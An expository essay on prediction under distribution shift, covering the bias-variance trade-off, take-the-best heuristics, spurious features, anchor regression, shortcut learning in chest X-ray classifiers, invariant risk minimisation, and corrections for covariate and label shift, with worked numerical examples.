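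### How leaving things out can raise accuracy

Levins's reasons for simplifying were mostly practical, since nobody could measure all the parameters or solve the equations. There is also a statistical reason, which applies even when data are easy to collect and the computer is fast enough.

Suppose a doctor wants to know how long patients in her hospital stay on average after a certain operation. The true average is 7.5 days, but she doesn't know this. Individual stays have a variance of 16, so a typical stay differs from the average by about four days. She can use the national figure of 6 days or average the stays of a few local patients.

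The national figure is off by 1.5 days, so its squared error is 1.5², or 2.25. The local average has no systematic error, but it depends on which patients happen to be in the sample. For n independent stays, its variance is 16/n, which is also its expected squared error. This is 4.00 with four patients, 2.29 with seven and 2.00 with eight. To minimize expected squared error, the doctor should therefore use the national figure until she has records for eight of her own patients, even though that figure is wrong for her hospital.

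This is an example of the bias-variance decomposition. Let f(x) be the true average answer for an input x, and let f̂ be the model that a learning method produces from a random training sample. The expected squared error on a new case is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

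Bias here has a narrower meaning than inductive bias. It is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have been given. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and noise is the variation that no model can predict from the input. If the doctor wants to predict a single patient's stay, noise adds 16 to the expected squared error of each method. The total is then 18.25 for the national figure, 20 for an estimate from four local patients, and 18 for an estimate from eight.

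She could also mix the two estimates. With four local patients, the best mixture gives their average a weight of 36% and the national figure 64%, and its squared error is 1.44. Finding these exact weights requires knowing how far off the national figure is, but a rough guess may be good enough. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, similarly pulls its estimated coefficients towards zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance by more.

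The same trade-off appears in curve fitting. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. Polynomials of higher degree can bend more often, so each increase in degree brought the curve closer to the sampled temperatures. But polynomials of degree 4 predicted the other days best. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3, and added noise. A polynomial of degree 10 can match that curve with enough data and one of degree 2 never can, but with 30 observations the polynomial of degree 2 predicted better.

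The best amount of simplification therefore depends on the environment as well as the amount of data. If the doctor worked at a hospital where the national figure was off by four days, its squared error would be 16, and an average of two local patients would be expected to beat it. Which estimate is better can also change after she has collected the data. If her hospital adopts a new technique that shortens every stay by two days, the true average falls to 5.5. The average of the eight earlier patients now has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2, so its expected squared error is 6. More records from before the change could reduce the variance but never bring the total below 4. The national figure is now off by only half a day, so its squared error is 0.25.

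### Simple rules that fit their environment

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton apply this reasoning to the rules of thumb that people use. They argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, depending on the environment. Many psychologists had assumed that rules of thumb trade accuracy for speed, so that anyone with unlimited time should use all the information available. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "study of ecological rationality" for the study of which rules succeed in which environments.

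Their main example is a rule called take-the-best, which guesses which of two things has more of some quality, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone using the rule has a list of yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, ordered by how often each cue has pointed to the larger city in the past. They go down the list until they reach a cue that is true of only one of the cities, then choose that city and ignore the rest of the list.

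In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression and tallying on 20 problems from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. Regression gave each cue a weight calculated from the data, while tallying counted the cues on each side. Each method learned from half of the data and made predictions for the other half. Take-the-best was right in about 71% of the new comparisons, tallying in 69% and regression in 68%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while the other two used 7.7. The differences in accuracy are small, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

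Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the result to variance. The cues in the city problem are correlated, and a method that estimates these correlations from a small sample will often get them wrong, whereas take-the-best ignores them. To test this explanation, they compared take-the-best, in two artificial environments, with a version that takes the earlier cues into account when ranking the later ones. Take-the-best was more accurate where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, and less accurate where the cues were unrelated to each other and each outweighed all the later ones combined. It had no bias in either environment, so almost all of the difference came from variance.

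*Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments* (Lee and Zhang, 2012) identifies two regularities that Take-the-best relies on to stop searching early with little loss. The cues it finds early must matter more than the later ones, and they must also be good predictors of what the later ones would show.

In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and several other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but they did better with larger samples. This suggested that the rule's advantage came only from having little data. Brighton later found that Chater's team had tested the methods on all the cities, including those in the training sample, which favours any method that fits its training data closely. When he tested them only on new cities,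 take-the-best did best at every sample size.

Brighton's correction is convincing for the city problem, but it doesn't show that simple rules are better in general, and Gigerenzer and Brighton don't claim that it does. They accept that a complex method can start to outperform a simple one as the data grow. Their artificial environments show how hard it is to predict which method will do better. Mathematicians had proved that take-the-best is unbiased in environments like the one where it was outperformed, so someone who chose it because it seemed to match the environment would have chosen the worse method.

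These comparisons also took the training and test cases for each problem from the same dataset. A rule that stops at the first useful cue could do badly in a country where that cue means something else. If the top football clubs there play in small, wealthy towns, take-the-best will choose the smaller town whenever it relies on the football cue, without checking the cues that could have corrected it.

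## Features that predict in one environment only

The football cue is an environment-dependent feature, meaning an input whose relation to the right answer differs between environments. Such inputs are also called spurious features or shortcuts in the machine learning literature. Nobody can tell from one country's data that the cue will mislead in another, and a learning method that minimises error will give the cue a lot of weight if it predicts well in the training data. The following example shows how much accuracy this gains in one environment and how much it can lose in another.

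### Two clues to one illness

Suppose that doctors want to estimate how severe a patient's infection is before a full examination settles the matter. They have two numbers for each patient. The first, X₁, is the amount of bacteria the patient took in, which helps to cause the illness. The second, X₂, is the result of a quick blood test, which measures the severity with some error. If Y is the severity, then on a suitable scale

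$$Y = X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 = Y + V$$

U is everything else that affects how severe an infection is, and has a variance of 1. V is the error of the blood test, and its variance s depends on the laboratory. Both have a mean of zero and are independent of each other and of X₁. The hospital that supplied the training data has a good laboratory, with s = 0.25.

A model that gives the blood test a weight of w and the exposure a weight of 1 − w predicts (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂. Since X₁ is Y − U and X₂ is Y + V, the prediction is off by wV − (1 − w)U, so its mean squared error is

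$$R(w, s) = (1-w)^2 + w^2 s$$

The best weight is 1/(1 + s), which is 0.8 in the training hospital and gives an error of 0.20. A model that uses only the exposure has an error of 1.00, so anyone who judges by the training hospital has good reason to rely mostly on the blood test. More records from that hospital would only bring the estimated weight closer to 0.8.

Suppose a second hospital has a poor laboratory, with s = 4. The first model's error rises to 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.60. The exposure model still has an error of 1.00, because it doesn't use the laboratory. The two models have equal error at s = 1.5. The table adds two intermediate weights.

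| Weight on the blood test | Error at s = 0.25 | Error at s = 4 | Value of s above which exposure alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The model with a weight of 0.2 beats the exposure model in both hospitals. If the doctors know only that no laboratory is worse than s = 4, this weight minimizes the largest possible error. If s can be anything up to a limit S, the weight that minimizes the worst-case error is 1/(1 + S), and that error is S/(1 + S), which is always below 1. With a limit of 9, for example, the weight is 0.1 and the error is 0.90. The doctors should therefore use the blood test less but not drop it, unless laboratories can be arbitrarily bad, in which case the best weight falls to zero.

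The weight of 0.2, which guards against the worst case, more than triples the error in the training hospital, from 0.20 to 0.65. If nine patients in ten come from hospitals with s = 0.25 and the tenth from one with s = 4, the weight with the lowest average error is about 0.62. But with that weight, the error at the hospital with the poor laboratory is 1.66.

### What it means for a model to be robust

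People often call a model robust without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a definition with four parts. There is a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which may change. There is also a domain, which is the range of changes that matter, and a tolerance, which is how much the target may move. The target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every value m in the domain D,

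$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M) = m\big) \le \alpha$$

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, α is the tolerance, and "do" means setting M to m by intervening. This definition concerns one model under several conditions, unlike Levins's robust theorems, which concerned agreement between several models.

In the example, the target is the model's error, the modifier is the laboratory's error variance, and the domain runs from 0.25 to 4. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5. Over this domain, the error changes by 2.40 with a weight of 0.8 and by 0.94 with a weight of 0.5, so neither model is robust. It changes by 0.15 with a weight of 0.2 and stays constant for the exposure model, which has a weight of 0. The exposure model is therefore the most stable of the four, but the model with a weight of 0.2 is more accurate at every laboratory in the domain. Freiesleben and Grote take good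 performance under training conditions as the starting point for robustness, and the example shows why stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

### Whether relying on such a feature must end in failure

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the statistician Ernest Fokoué draws a much stronger conclusion. He divides a model's inputs into causal features, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose relation to it changes. His theorem has three parts. First, any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a worst-case error above R\*, the error that the causal mechanism leaves. Second, a predictor that uses only the causal features has an error of R\* in every environment. Third, a model trained in the ordinary way in one environment will use spurious features if they improve its predictions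 there. He later restates the first part as "any model using spurious features will fail under distribution shift".

The two-feature example fits his set-up, since the exposure is a causal feature and the relation between the blood test and severity changes with the laboratory. His second and third claims hold, since the exposure model has an error of 1.00 everywhere and ordinary training gives the blood test a weight of 0.8. But the first claim is false if s stays between 0.25 and 4, because the model that gives the blood test a weight of 0.2 has a worst error of 0.80.

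The proof has a mistake in one step. Fokoué observes that the relation between the feature and the answer will have changed in some environment, and infers that the model's error there must be too high. The error will usually be higher than that of the best model for that environment, but not necessarily higher than the causal model's. At a laboratory with s = 1, for instance, the model with a weight of 0.8 has an error of 0.68. The best possible error there is 0.50, but the causal model's is still 1.00.

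The claim is true for other collections of environments. If s has no limit, every model that uses the blood test has an unlimited worst-case error. The relation could also reverse, for example if some laboratory reports its results on an upside-down scale, so that X₂ = −Y + V. Even a weight of 0.2 then gives an error of at least 1.44, however precise the laboratory is, and doctors who might receive results from either kind of laboratory would do best to ignore the test. Fokoué's first claim therefore needs an assumption about how far the relation can change, and whether the claim is true depends mostly on that assumption.

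Fokoué's definition of a spurious feature requires only that the feature's relation to the answer differs between environments, so it can include a blood test. He could object that nobody would call a blood test spurious, since it measures the illness, and his own example is a hospital watermark on an X-ray. But it would be hard to narrow the definition without knowing in advance which differences are harmless.

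In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks using real data from areas such as health, employment and education. Each task covered several environments. Some models used only features that plausibly cause the outcome, and others used all available features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the training environments and in new ones. This is evidence against the idea that causal features are always the safer choice. However, the data were tables about people, where relations may drift without reversing, so the result may not carry over to photographs or to deliberate manipulation.

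### Between least squares and the causal coefficients

Someone who expects moderate changes needs a compromise between ordinary least squares and causal coefficients. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the lowest squared error on the training data. Causal coefficients describe how much Y changes when somebody changes an input directly. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) explain in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* that causal coefficients also have the lowest worst-case error over certain classes of environments. But these classes include changes of any size. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021) note in *Distributional Anchor Regression* that causal coefficients are hard to identify and often predict less well when the changes are bounded.

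Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method with a parameter that moves the solution from one extreme towards the other. It requires a variable A, the anchor, which influences the other variables without being influenced by them. The anchor might record which hospital or which year each case came from. For any coefficients b, the method splits the prediction error Y − Xᵀb into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the part that is left. If A records the hospital, the first part is the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression then minimises

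$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\big]$$

where P_A picks out the part that A predicts and Id − P_A the rest. With γ = 1 the two parts count equally, which is ordinary least squares. With a larger γ, the method puts more effort into removing errors that are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal coefficients, provided that the anchor affects Y only through the inputs.

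Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the answer:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high X also tends to occur together with a high H, which raises Y further, and least squares takes advantage of this with a coefficient of 1.67. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. In a new environment, a constant shift t replaces A in the equation for X. The errors then follow from the equations:

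| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

Least squares is best without a shift, anchor regression is best after a moderate shift, and the causal coefficient is best when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for data from a linear system of this kind,

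$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)\big)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^{\mathsf T} b)^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is the highest expected squared error over a set of shifts, C^γ. Minimising the left-hand side, which uses only training data, therefore minimises the highest error over those shifts. In the example, the set contains every shift of X up to the square root of γ, which is about 2.24 for γ = 5. The highest error over this set is 4.43 for anchor regression, 5.00 for the causal coefficient and 5.44 for least squares.

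The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. If the training hospitals differed in their patients' ages but all used the same scanner, the guarantee would cover a new mix of ages but not a new scanner. Users also have to choose γ, which means guessing how large future shifts will be. The causal coefficient is not safe under every kind of shift either. In another example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the hidden variable shifts instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

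Anchor regression guards against shifts in averages, so its guarantee doesn't cover the blood test, whose error changes in variance but still averages zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues mention an older result that covers this case. If a new environment adds independent measurement error to the inputs, the expected squared error rises by the variance of the added error times the square of the coefficient, summed over the inputs. Guarding against such errors is therefore equivalent to using the penalty in ridge regression. Raising s from 0.25 to 4 adds 3.75w² to the expected squared error, and a model fitted with this penalty gives the blood test a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Ridge regression appeared earlier as a remedy for small samples, but here it would help even with unlimited data from the training hospital.

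### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In these examples, someone knows which feature may change. The developer of an image model usually doesn't, because the network forms its own features from thousands of pixels. Researchers usually call it shortcut learning when a network relies on features that predict the answer in its training data but are not the ones its developers had in mind.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, uses a well-known example with cows and camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture or camels on beige sand, and a few show the reverse. A network can reach zero training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige pictures as camels, and memorising the exceptions. It will then recognise new cows on pasture but not on beaches. Lopez-Paz points out that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that uses spurious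 correlations, as the exposure model does.

The best-known real cases come from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. A model that guesses at random has an expected AUC of 0.5.

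The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse on each training hospital separately, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This pattern strongly suggests that the network reached 0.931 partly by detecting which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861. Such a rule is useless within a single hospital, where all patients get the same score.

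Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the small regions that the researchers examined were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

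To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
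| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new images from the hospitals they were trained on, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital didn't help, and the networks did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the groups of training images differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

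The evidence that the shortcut did harm in Indiana is weaker. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia images, so the estimates there are rough. The 95% interval for the 0.641 in the first row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819). Also, in the main experiment, the network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals lost the most accuracy in Indiana but still scored higher there than the NIH network (0.725) and the Mount Sinai network (0.756), though these intervals overlap too. As with the blood test, a large drop does not prove that another available model would have done better.

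Every figure comes from held-out images, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. The test images also represented the two hospitals accurately, and the shortcut worked there. This case therefore doesn't fit very well with Freiesleben and Grote's main explanation for shortcuts, which is unrepresentative samples, such as a dataset in which most of the COVID-19 patients happen to be women.

Training and using a model in the same hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common in the images from the wards. Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that might work in every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can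 detect the condition from the tube. Such a network would miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

### COVID-19 and later work

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several of them had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so a network could get the right answer by identifying the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

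DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap in performance. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had lungs that looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on the first dataset.

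DeGrave and colleagues tested what the networks were using by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. In another test, moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

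Some of these shortcuts carried over to the other dataset. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can use sex to gain accuracy in both without using any signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. The exact share is uncertain because they showed that networks could use these shortcuts but did not measure how much each one contributed.

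These studies used networks from 2018 and 2020, but researchers have continued to find the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each look for one shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the source of DeGrave's Spanish positive images, so a dataset can pass these two checks and still contribute to other shortcuts when researchers combine it with different data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. It recommends checking datasets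 for such problems before training models on them.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If developers have data from several environments, they could try to make the learning method find the stable features by itself. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. It divides a model into two parts. A representation φ turns the input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into an answer. In a form equivalent to the one that Fokoué gives, the method solves

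$$\min_{w,\, \phi} \sum_{e} R_e(w, \phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R_e(w, \phi) = \min_{v} R_e(v, \phi) \ \text{ for each } e$$

where Rₑ(w, φ) is the model's expected error in training environment e, and v stands for any predictor that could take the place of w. The condition requires a single predictor to be the best possible one for these features in every training environment at once. If a feature deserves different weights in different environments, the representation has to leave it out.

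Suppose the doctors have records from two hospitals, with s = 0.25 and s = 1. The best weight on the blood test is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so no model that uses the test can be best in both. When a model uses only the exposure, the best weight is 1 in both hospitals. IRM therefore drops the blood test, and its error is 1.00 in every hospital.

The exact condition is too hard to impose on a neural network, so developers instead add a penalty for each environment in which scaling all the model's predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

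Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to classify each digit as below five or not, but reversed a quarter of the labels, so recognising every digit correctly would give only 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on colour and was about 17% accurate in the test environment, while a network trained with IRM was about 67% accurate.

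IRM has been much less successful on more realistic data. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of its inventors, compared it and other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. Each collection contained several environments, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. They tested each network on an environment left out of its training, a task known as domain generalisation. With careful tuning, ordinary training was about as good as the best of the specialised methods, and IRM had no general advantage over it.

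The two-feature example suggests one reason. Ordinary training on equal numbers of records from the two hospitals gives the blood test a weight of about 0.62. The resulting model's error is 0.24 in the first hospital and 0.53 in the second. In a third hospital, its error would exceed IRM's 1.00 only if s were above 2.25, more than twice its value in the worse of the first two. In the coloured digits, by contrast, the relation between colour and label reversed, so dropping the colour was clearly right.

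Choosing λ is also difficult. Developers usually choose such settings by measuring the error on held-out cases. If those cases come from the training hospitals, developers will end up choosing ordinary training, which has an average error of 0.38 there, against 1.00 for the method. Cases from the new environment would show which setting works best there, but the method is meant to work without them.

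IRM can also reject features that doctors would want to keep. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of having pneumonia. At NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the chance is only 11%. The shadow is a real sign of the disease in both places, but no single rule for turning it into a probability is best in both, so the exact version of IRM would reject it. The COVID-19 data would give the method even less information, because each source contained only one label.

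In a 2020 theoretical analysis, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail to find the stable features, even in a simple linear setting, unless there are more training environments than environment-dependent features. They also showed that, with neural networks, IRM can fail badly when the new environment differs too much from the training environments, which is when people would most want to use it.

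Researchers still disagree about what the benchmark results mean. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks are unsuitable for judging such methods, because their shifts do not make environment-dependent features harmful enough. In most of these benchmarks, models that do better in the training environments also do better in the new ones, so there is little to gain from dropping environment-dependent features. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks as tests of IRM, but it also means that faulty implementation alone cannot explain IRM's lack of success on them. If real deployments resemble the benchmarks, ordinary training is a reasonable choice.

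Some researchers still support the idea behind IRM. Lopez-Paz argues that people should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds when the environment changes, and outlines how one might test language models' statements this way. Fokoué recommends IRM as a remedy for distribution shift and suggests treating hospitals as the environments. He claims that IRM recovers the causal features, which requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Two hospitals with equally good laboratories would not meet this condition, because the best weight for the blood test would be 0.8 in both and IRM would keep the test.

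## How environments change

The blood test misled doctors at the second hospital because its relation to the illness was weaker there. Environments also change in ways that leave such relations intact, and developers can sometimes correct for those changes without any new right answers (or labels, as the machine learning literature calls them). The distribution of cases splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

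$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Under covariate shift, the frequency of each input, P(X), changes, while the probability of each answer for a given input, P(Y | X), stays fixed. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs among cases with a given answer, P(X | Y), stays fixed. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes.

### Covariate shift

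A simplified model can fail in a new environment even when the relation it approximates has not changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. A stop sign is still a stop sign in the dark, but the model may not recognize it.

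Suppose that the true relation is Y = X², and a developer fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is Y = X − 1/6. In that range it is never off by more than 0.17, and its mean squared error is about 0.006. At X = 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the right answer is 4. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the mean squared error is 1.34, about 240 times as large. The true relation has not changed, but the inputs have moved to a part of the curve that the line approximates poorly.

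If the old and new inputs overlap, developers can repair this error with importance weighting. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, describe the method. It multiplies the loss on each training case by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is the frequency of that input in the new environment divided by its frequency in the old one. Calculating the weights requires inputs from the new environment but no labels.

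For example, suppose 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, and these shares swap at deployment. The straight line that best fits the training data has a mean squared error of 0.063 in training and 0.26 at deployment. If the developer gives the rare training cases a weight of 9 and the common ones a weight of 1/9, the best line has an error of 0.063 at deployment, as low as any straight line can achieve there. However, the estimate is noisier because a tenth of the cases now carry most of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones. If the training data contain no inputs above 1, weighting cannot help. The same problem arises with weather more extreme than any on record.

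The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting matters when the family of candidate functions leaves out the true relation, as the straight lines do here. A developer who fitted parabolas instead would find the right curve from either range of inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the family contains the true relation, ordinary fitting on the old data finds the best predictor for the new environment and needs fewer cases than weighting.

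This seems to favour large neural networks, which can approximate almost any relation. Gogolashvili and colleagues think this is why large networks often cope better with covariate shift, but they also prove that very flexible models can still need weighting if the true relation lies outside their family. It is less clear whether weighting works on networks. In 2019 experiments, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weighting affected a deep network early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. Flexibility also doesn't help where there are no data for choosing between the curves a network can represent.

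Importance weighting also assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed fixed, and the new inputs alone can't confirm this. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, or because a database fault replaces some users' activity with zero. People who have really stopped listening are likely to leave, but many users with false zeros are as active as ever.

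Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and used weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and missed cases. When listeners' behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming the score had not changed. With the database fault, weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change was off by 0.09. Hodge and colleagues list such faults among the causes of covariate shift, including a module that supplies temperatures in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. But this fault also changes the relation between the recorded input and the answer, because a reading of 30 then means a hot day instead of a frosty one.

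### Label shift

A disease often produces the same symptoms wherever it occurs, even if it is much more common in some places than in others. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this as its motivating case for label shift. Suppose 90% of sick people test positive (the test's sensitivity) and 90% of healthy people test negative (its specificity). The table shows the test's results for 1,000 people in each of two populations.

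| | 30% are sick | 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people who test positive | 270 | 18 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 70 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 79% | 16% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from 79% to 16%, although the test is as accurate for sick people and for healthy people as before. A learned model that reports a 79% risk for people who test positive will greatly overestimate their risk in the second population.

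Developers can correct this with one multiplication if they know how common the disease is in both populations. Write π for the prevalence, the share of people who are sick. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{old}})}$$

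With prevalences of 30% and 2%, the factor is 1/21. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, which become 1/21, or a risk of about 4.5%. In the second population, a doctor who wants to treat patients whose true risk exceeds 50% would have to treat only those with an uncorrected prediction above 95%. The same method lets a model keep using the lung shadow that invariant risk minimisation would have rejected, because it converts the 84% risk at Mount Sinai into the 11% risk at NIH.

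The correction keeps patients in the same order, so label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. A developer who compares only AUCs between the two populations would therefore not notice that the model predicts a 50% risk when the true risk is 4.5%.

The new prevalence may be unknown, but the share of positive results reveals it. If q is the prevalence, the share of people who test positive is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). In the second population 11.6% test positive, so q = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2%. With more than two classes, the same step uses a matrix C, which records how often the classifier gives each answer to cases of each true class. As *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out, the new prevalences are

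$$q = C^{-1}\tilde{q}$$

where q̃ lists the shares of each answer in the new population. Lipton and colleagues proved that this approach works even with an inaccurate or biased classifier, provided that C has an inverse. A test that gives positive results equally often for sick and healthy people fails this condition.

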